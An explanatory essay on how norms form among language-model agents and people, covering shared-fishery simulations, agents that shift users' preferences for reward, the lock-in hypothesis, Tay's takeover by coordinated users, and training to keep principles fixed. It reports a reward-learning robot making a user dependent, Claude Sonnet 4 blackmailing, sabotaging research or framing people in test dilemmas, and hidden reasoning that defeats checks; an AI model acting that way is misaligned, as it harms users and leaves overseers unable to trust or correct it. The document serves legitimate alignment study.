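Everyone who plays a naming game gains by matching. Hawkins and colleagues distinguish such conventions from prescriptive norms, which can require people to act against their own interest. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, studied a problem that calls for the second kind, in which language-model agents fish from a shared lake. After each harvest the stock R grows by

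r R (1 − R/K)

where K is the most the lake can hold. If K is 100 and 50 units remain, the lake regains 5 units at the slow growth rate (r = 0.2) and 15 at the fast one (r = 0.6).

In each round, every agent decides how hard to fish and may give up some of its own payoff to punish another. It also sees how a few others have fared. The agents then propose rules in plain language and vote, and all of them receive the winning rule for the next round. Nobody tells them how their actions translate into payoffs. A run ends when the fish stock collapses, when the first agent starves, or after 50 rounds. The researchers tested seven models with ten runs per condition, and gave the agents starting maxims that were selfish, altruistic (such as "Preserve the lake for future generations"), or a mixture of the two.

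In the slow-growing lake, the larger models lasted longer when they started out altruistic, but the smaller ones collapsed early regardless of their maxims. In the fast-growing lake, groups of DeepSeek-R1 agents often reached the 50-round limit, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o groups lasted about 30 rounds. Some altruistic groups of smaller models starved because they fished too little.

Gupta and colleagues then removed parts of the system for three of the models.

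| What the agents could do | Average rounds survived |
|---|---|
| Neither see others' results nor vote | 16.2 |
| See others' results only | 17.6 |
| Vote only | 27.1 |
| Both | about 23 |

The last figure follows from the overall average of 21.0 that they report, if each version had the same number of runs. They conclude that a group needs some form of coordination, whether by imitation or by an explicit rule. Their results support voting much more strongly than imitation, which by itself added little more than one round. An agent that copies the most successful fisher may well be copying whoever overfished most recently. Voting alone didn't help every model. GPT-4o groups lasted 16.7 rounds with it, while groups using the other two models averaged 32.3.

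A group of models can also arrive at a bad norm. In *Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language*, Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami (2024) gave seven GPT-4 agents a test on which cheating gained about 30 points. Afterwards, an agent could give up 20 points to take 90 from another. In two of the ten runs with the boldest and most vengeful agents, almost every agent cheated, and agents who punished the cheating were punished for disturbing the peace. A newcomer who learned that group's norms from its punishments would learn not to punish cheating.

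### People and agents together

Studies of groups made up only of models can't show how people would respond to them. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, 1,152 people played games in which each player could gain by not cooperating. People usually cooperate less with machines than with each other. The researchers gave each agent a selfish, cooperative or fair character, and only the fair agents got as much cooperation from people as human players did. The fair agents sometimes broke promises made before the game, as human players did, but still established cooperation as a norm. An agent that always gives way may therefore have less influence on a group's habits than one that expects something in return.

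People may also treat a majority of machines much as they treat a majority of people. *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams* examined how participants weighed what most advisers said against how accurate those advisers were. It found no significant difference between human and AI advisers, though this doesn't prove that there is none.

Agents can affect a group's norms without taking part in the group, by judging the behaviour that people describe to them. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* gives figures showing that about 1.9% of messages to ChatGPT ask for personal advice or help with decisions about other people. If a model consistently tells people that a neighbour was rude, its view of rudeness may spread.

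These studies examine the third step of the loop, in which people adjust to agents. To study the whole loop, researchers would have to retrain the agents on what the participants did and then have both sides play again.

### When an agent can change what people want

The agents described so far changed a custom by accident. An agent that learns from reward can also change one because doing so earns it more reward. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) describes this with a reward function R_θ, where θ stands for the person's current preferences. The same event can earn different rewards at different values of θ, and the agent's actions can change θ.

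Suppose Ruth likes to make her own tea. On each of two days, the robot can either help her make it or bring her a finished cup. If it brings her a finished cup on the first day, she gets used to being served, and on the second day she wants only to be served.

| Ruth's preference | Reward for helping | Reward for delivering |
|---|---|---|
| Make her own tea | 5 | 2 |
| Be served | 1 | 10 |

Helping on both days earns 5 + 5 = 10, while delivering on both days earns 2 + 10 = 12, so a robot that maximises the total satisfaction Ruth feels over the two days will make her dependent on it. It can do this without wanting to manipulate her and, unlike the chatbots that learned to mislead particular users, without deceiving her. It will learn to deliver by trial and error if it gives enough weight to later reward. If the second day's reward is multiplied by a discount factor γ, delivering earns more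 when 2 + 10γ is greater than 5 + 5γ, that is, when γ is above 0.6.

Other ways of scoring the robot's behaviour have other costs:

| Scored by | Helping twice | Delivering twice | The cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her preference at the time | 10 | 12 | Rewards making her dependent |
| Her first preference | 10 | 4 | Ignores changes she makes for her own reasons, such as giving up caffeine |
| Her final preference | 10 | 20 | Rewards changing her even more |
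| Today's reward only | 5 today | 2 today | Ignores later harm, and would favour delivery if it pleased her slightly more today |
| Her first preference, with a ban on changing it | 10 | Not allowed | Also rules out teaching her a card game she would come to love |

Another option is to allow a change in Ruth's preferences only if she would approve of it both before and after. Ruth at first scores helping twice at 10 and delivering twice at 4, but once she has got used to being served, she would score them at 2 and 20. She would approve of the change only afterwards, so the rule forbids it. The robot could also aim for whatever Ruth would have wanted if it had never arrived, but nobody can observe that.

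*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* compares eight notions of alignment and similarly finds that each may either permit undesirable influence or make the agent too cautious to be practical. Designers therefore still have to decide which changes are legitimate, whatever formula they choose.

### The lock-in hypothesis

If millions of people consult the same few AI models, and developers train the next models on what those people write, the feedback loop could operate across a whole society. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that this could entrench false beliefs that people hold with confidence. In its mathematical model, this entrenchment has two causes, the feedback loop and people's excessive trust in the AI.

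A toy calculation shows how these combine. Suppose the residents have slight evidence that the home's owner forbids visitors after eight, enough to put the odds at 2.25 to 1, a probability of 69%. The robot learns this belief from them and repeats it. The residents mistake its answer for independent evidence and multiply their odds by 2.25, to get 5.1 to 1. When the robot learns the new belief and repeats it, the odds rise to 26 to 1, and one more round takes them to 657 to 1. Everyone is now 99.8% sure, though nobody has learned anything new about the owner. If the first evidence was misleading, the error is now very hard to correct.

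Beliefs about norms can also be false in this way. For example, each resident may come to think that all the others insist on first names, when the others are only copying the robots.

In simulations, a feedback loop reduced the diversity of knowledge and values, and the loss was visible before the group became locked in. In the real conversations collected in WildChat, the range of concepts fell around the release of new model versions. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* describes this as partial support for the hypothesis, which seems fair. A new version may attract different users or encourage them to ask about different things, and either could narrow the range without changing anybody's mind. A narrower range also doesn't show that people have become confident of something false.

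A trial in care homes could separate these explanations. Researchers would randomly assign each home robots that follow the majority, robots that use each behaviour as often as the residents do, or no robots. Before the robots arrive and every few weeks afterwards, the researchers would ask residents in private what they prefer and what they think the others prefer. If the hypothesis applies to norms, the majority-following robots should make residents more confident about what the others prefer, and more often wrong. Staff could also notice the loss of diversity early enough to act. In the retirement village, the share of residents who used surnames had halved by week 13, but nearly a quarter of all residents still used them.

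## Deciding which changes an agent should accept

In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked to people on Twitter in the voice of a young American woman. Microsoft promised on Tay's website that it would get smarter the more people chatted with it, as quoted in International Business Times UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Within hours, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, Tay was parroting racially and politically charged posts, and it later generated its own. It tweeted more than 96,000 times before Microsoft suspended the account, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*.

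How users did this is less clear than most retellings suggest. Tay would repeat a sentence if someone asked it to, so it may have repeated some of the worst posts on request rather than learned them. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a specific vulnerability, but did not explain what the vulnerability was (The Next Web, 2016). The company had built filters and tested Tay on a small group of users, but such a group is unlikely to include people who organise against the product. In its apology, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Microsoft said that the tweets did not represent what it stood for. It took Tay offline and promised to bring it back only when it could better anticipate malicious intent.

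Any agent that adapts to whoever gives it feedback has this weakness, because a small organised group can supply most of the feedback. Trusting strangers less is not enough to fix this. Suppose the care-home robot accepts comments through a public website and combines them using the evidence rule from Olson and Forbus. A carer says that loud music at night is forbidden, and the robot commits 0.9 of its belief to that. Fifty strangers say it is allowed, and the robot commits 0.1 of its belief to each of their statements. It still ends up with a belief of 0.95 that the music is allowed. If it recognised the strangers as one organised group and counted them once, that belief would be about 0.01.

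### Whose feedback counts

People can disagree about a rule in good faith. Suppose a resident scalds his hand in the care-home kitchen, and the staff want a new rule that residents may use the kettle only when a staff member is present. If the robot accepts the rule, it will keep the kettle off and ask residents to wait. Ruth and four of the other 11 residents make their own tea, and most of those five object.

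During the first week, the robot hears 30 comments. One carer reminds it of the rule 21 times, and three residents object nine times between them. The manager then asks all 12 residents and six staff in private.

| What the robot counts | In favour of the rule | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Comments | 21 of 30 | 70% |
| People who commented | 1 of 4 | 25% |
| Everyone who lives or works there | 11 of 18 | 61% |
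| Residents | 6 of 12 | 50% |
| Residents who make their own tea | 1 of 5 | 20% |

Counting comments favours whoever has the energy to comment most often. Counting the people who spoke up is little better, because it leaves out anyone who is shy, ill or afraid of annoying the staff. Asking everyone fixes both problems, but gives a resident who never enters the kitchen the same say as Ruth.

The usual mathematical argument for adding up what people want doesn't settle how much say each person should have. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, trace it to a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If every person and the AI system maximise expected utility, and the system always prefers what everybody prefers, then the system's utility must be a weighted sum of theirs:

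U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

The theorem does not specify the weights, though Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal. If each kettle user's vote counts w times as much as anyone else's, the rule has 10 + w votes for it and 3 + 4w against. It loses its majority once w is above 2⅓. Residents could argue for a high weight because they would have to wait for their tea every day, while staff could reply that they have to treat the burns. The theorem also assumes that everyone has the same beliefs, but the staff probably think another scald is more likely than Ruth does.

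The wording of the question matters too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine that most users say they would enjoy a language model that can generate copyrighted short stories. This doesn't show that those users think such a model is right, all things considered. Similarly, Ruth might want the kettle for herself but think that residents with unsteady hands shouldn't use it alone. A majority of residents could answer yes to "Do you want to use the kettle?" and no to "Should residents be allowed to use it unsupervised?"

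### How much agreement, and for how long

With 11 of 18 in favour, the kettle rule passes by a simple majority but falls one vote short of two thirds. A high threshold protects the existing arrangement, whether that arrangement is good or bad. A designer could require more agreement for changes that take something away from a minority than for changes that affect everyone equally. The kettle rule would then need the higher level of support.

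The home could also try the rule for four weeks. The trial would show how long residents wait for tea, but almost nothing about safety. If scalds happen about once a year, any four weeks have a 93% chance of passing without one, with or without the rule. So the manager should not treat a month without accidents as proof that the rule works.

When a robot's own behaviour influences what people come to expect, it is safer for the rule to lapse at the end of the trial unless people renew it, because its supporters then have to make their case again. If the rule continues unless someone objects, residents who have got used to waiting may say nothing, and the robot may take their silence for consent.

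Somebody also needs the authority to reverse a change. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) uses the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's distinction between *primary rules*, which govern behaviour, and *secondary rules*, which govern how other rules become valid. The kettle rule is primary. Examples of secondary rules are "the residents' meeting can cancel any kitchen rule" and "any carer can switch off the kettle in an emergency, but only until the next meeting".

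A robot can safely learn many primary rules from daily feedback. Letting it learn secondary rules the same way is much riskier, because an organised group could first teach it that only their votes count and then change whatever they like. Leibo and colleagues describe medieval Iceland, where an elected "law speaker" recited the law and had the final word on what it said, but did not run its enforcement. The care home could likewise name a person to tell the robot which rules are in force, so the robot never has to infer this from the balance of complaints.

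### Following the norms people have now

Good procedures can still produce a bad rule, so a designer also has to decide what standard the robot should judge rules by. Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, argue that AI systems should learn what is *appropriate* in each setting, meaning what the people there approve and disapprove of. They think societies contain disagreements that argument will not remove, and hold together because they have ways of managing conflict, such as customs, courts and legislatures. They reject the idea that humanity has a hidden shared goal for machines to discover.

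On this account, no single standard suits every community, and an attempt to write one would please nobody. A kitchen robot should therefore learn this kitchen's norms, even where they differ from the notice on the wall. While the residents and staff are still arguing about the kettle, the robot has no settled norm to follow, and the home's procedures for resolving disputes matter most. Leibo and colleagues stress that people who lose such a dispute must have reasons to stay engaged, which is a good argument for letting Ruth reopen the question later.

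The obvious objection is that people have approved of terrible things. Leibo and colleagues concede this, citing slavery, which many societies once considered appropriate. They also cite research showing that women volunteer for unrewarding tasks, are asked to do them, and agree to do them more often than men. If the women in a home always wash up, a robot that learns from the group will treat washing up as the women's job.

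Leibo and colleagues reply that a sense of what is appropriate can also drive reform, because people demand changes that fit who they think they are. Legislators can change a law deliberately, and people who at first obey it only when watched may come to believe in it. They add that an outside standard would be some other community's morality. Their account explains how a society can improve, but it gives the robot little guidance while a norm is still in place. Handing a towel to the same women every evening may even help sustain a norm that most people privately dislike. A designer who takes this approach should at least let the robot follow a norm without enforcing it on others.

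### Asking what people could agree to

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to follow standards that suit their role and that everyone with a stake in the system has negotiated and accepted. They don't think existing preferences are a good enough guide, partly because people adapt to what is available. After a year without the kettle, Ruth may no longer want it, and her contentment would be poor evidence that the rule was fair. They think a good assistant admits that it is unsure what people want, leaves hard choices to them, and lets their values change without steering the change.

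With this approach, the agent considers what a rule is for. The kettle rule is meant to prevent scalds, and a dispenser that pours one cup at a time might do that while letting Ruth make her own tea. All 18 people might accept it. A robot that only followed current norms would have no reason to suggest the dispenser, because nobody in the home uses one yet.

Fully working out what everyone would accept is usually too difficult. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) therefore proposes that AI systems use approximations suited to the time and computing power they have, and cites evidence that people do the same. For example, the robot might follow an existing custom when two people reach for the same mug, but ask for a meeting about the kettle.

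But nobody has actually made the agreement that a robot imagines. Leibo and colleagues point out that communities differ even in which arguments they accept, and that outsiders often can't tell a sound new argument from an elaborate excuse. Current models may also reason unreliably about such questions. Center for Human Progress' *Teaching AI Agents to Cooperate* (2026) cites a study in which four leading models changed a moral judgement in 0–22% of cases when the same considerations came in a different order. The robot shouldn't decide what the residents would agree to if its judgement of the kettle rule depends on whether it is told first about the scald or about Ruth's independence.

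Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can answer much of this, because they call for real negotiation and limited agreement. The residents and staff only have to agree on what this robot does with this kettle, not on how much risk an old person should take, and robots elsewhere can follow different standards. That works well when a compromise like the dispenser exists, but otherwise the result depends on what happens if the talks fail. If the kettle stays on until everyone agrees, the residents who use it can hold out indefinitely, and if it stays off, the staff can. The designer still has to choose one of these defaults, and either one favors one side.

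### Keeping some principles fixed

A designer could instead set a few principles that feedback cannot change and leave everything else to local custom. The designer might forbid the robot to deceive residents, help humiliate anyone or stop people from complaining, but let the home decide who gets tea first and who may use the kettle. If Tay had reliably followed such a principle, it would have refused to post abuse however many users asked. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out how the model should behave and why, is a working example of principles that come from a developer and not from users' ratings.

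Broad principles often fail to settle the cases people argue about. "Protect residents from harm" supports both the staff, who fear another scald, and Ruth, who would lose some of her independence. Leibo and colleagues argue more generally that any principle acceptable to everybody would have very little content. A more serious objection is that the people who write the principles have moral blind spots. A machine permanently limited to the respectable opinions of 1800 would defend practices that almost everyone now condemns.

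People can still revise a principle that daily feedback can't change, through a slower and more deliberate process, as they do when they amend a country's constitution. An agent can also object to a rule without overriding it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) generated training examples for Claude, and their most effective set of instructions told the model to argue openly for changing unjust rules but leave the final decision to humans.

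This reply is most convincing for principles that protect people's ability to correct mistakes. Residents can complain if the robot wrongly enforces the kettle rule and get the rule changed, but if the robot learns to ignore complaints, they can no longer correct any of its mistakes.

### Learning from nine centuries of moral change

Another response to moral blind spots is to train agents on how moral views have changed in the past. For *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022, including books, newspapers and legal documents. They used it to train two versions of the language model Llama 3 for each century, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The 18 models stood in for the people of their time. To compare the models, the researchers summarised each one's answers to moral questions as 19 numbers, including a measure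 of how readily it would break one moral rule to keep another.

An agent then moved through the centuries, learning from each period's stand-in for its people. Qiu and colleagues set it three challenges:

- *Follow*: match the values of the current century. The score adds up the agent's similarity to each century's model, with a maximum of 1 per century.
- *Predict*: match values that are still to come. Resembling a later century earns more than resembling an earlier one.
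- *Coevolve*: influence people without holding them back. The stand-in for the people also trains on the agent's output, and the score measures how closely the stand-in's values match those of later centuries.

The simplest method, *lifelong* alignment, retrained the agent on each century's preferences. *Extrapolative* methods forecast how preferences would change and trained the agent on the forecast. If support for a punishment fell from 80% to 60% in a century, a straight-line forecast for the next century would be 40%. The researchers ran each method both with a separate reward model and with DPO, which doesn't use one. Where they tested two variants of a method, the table gives the better score.

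| Method | Follow, reward model | Follow, DPO | Predict, reward model | Predict, DPO | Coevolve, reward model | Coevolve, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifelong | 4.28 | 7.03 | 23.25 | 31.68 | 38.65 | 36.65 |
| Forecast one century ahead | 6.24 | 6.95 | 27.16 | 31.33 | Failed | 36.54 |
| Forecast two centuries ahead | 6.75 | 6.68 | 29.49 | 30.07 | Failed | 38.96 |

Forecasting did not reliably help. With DPO, the agent that made no forecasts scored highest even at matching future values. With a reward model, forecasting improved the first two scores, but in the Coevolve challenge it damaged the models so badly they could no longer follow instructions. Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory and far from conclusive.

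The historical models are also rough substitutes for people. They started from a modern language model, and the researchers found that the models had limited ability to reflect historical trends in values. More than 99% of the documents were in English. The scoring is a deeper problem, because Predict and Coevolve both reward agents for getting closer to whatever came later, even though Qiu and colleagues say they make no assumptions about the direction of moral progress. This is a reasonable way to measure foresight, but it measures moral progress only if later views were better.

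*The Lock-in Hypothesis*, published the following year, also did not provide a way to tell good moral change from bad. A care-home robot would need such a method before it could act on a forecast. Even if it correctly predicts that residents will accept the kettle rule next year, that is not a reason to impose the rule on them today.

### Can training keep a principle in place?

Principles that people have agreed on are of little use if the agent follows them only in situations like those in its training. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tested this on Claude Sonnet 4 using fictional dilemmas in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. It misbehaved in 22% of cases. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving properly in very similar dilemmas only reduced the rate to 15%.

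The researchers then used examples in which the AI also explained its behaviour in terms of ethics and values. Misbehaviour fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much of this data. Conversations in which the AI advised users facing ethical dilemmas worked just as well with one twenty-eighth of the data. They also led to better results on a broader set of alignment tests, even though giving advice is quite different from acting alone in a dilemma.

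The quality of the advice mattered a lot. The last step in preparing it was for Claude to rewrite each answer to fit the constitution more closely. Without this step, the model misbehaved in 19% of cases. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

These results make sense because demonstrations don't specify the goal or principle behind them. Ten recordings of a carer reaching for the blue mug fitted several goals, and an example of an AI refusing to blackmail someone could likewise fit many principles. Anthropic researchers make the same argument for *model spec midtraining*, which teaches a model what its written principles say, and the reasons for them, before it is trained on any demonstrations.

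Other evidence is less encouraging. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes training one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that chose to behave well, and another copy on documents about AIs that chose to behave badly. The first copy did better on multiple-choice questions that resembled the documents, but neither did consistently better in realistic conversations and agent tasks. On one test of concern for human well-being, the copy trained on documents about bad behaviour did better.

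The two companies' findings don't directly contradict each other. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, and its documents described fictional choices rather than a detailed set of principles. Anthropic combined its documents with other training. The comparison suggests that stories about good behaviour are not enough by themselves, though it can't show which of Anthropic's additions made the difference.

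In Anthropic's later *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) also cautions that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Checking whether a model has absorbed a principle is getting harder too. Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so a model that gives the right reasons for leaving the kettle on may have acted for other reasons.

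An agent that keeps learning also has to retain its principles through later training. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents lasted through a further round of reinforcement learning, but that round rewarded harmless behaviour, whereas users like Tay's would reward harmful behaviour. A better test would keep training the model on ratings from a mixed group of users, a few of whom consistently reward abuse, and measure how long its principles last. It should also measure whether the model learns the group's harmless new customs over the same period, because a model that resisted every change would otherwise pass.
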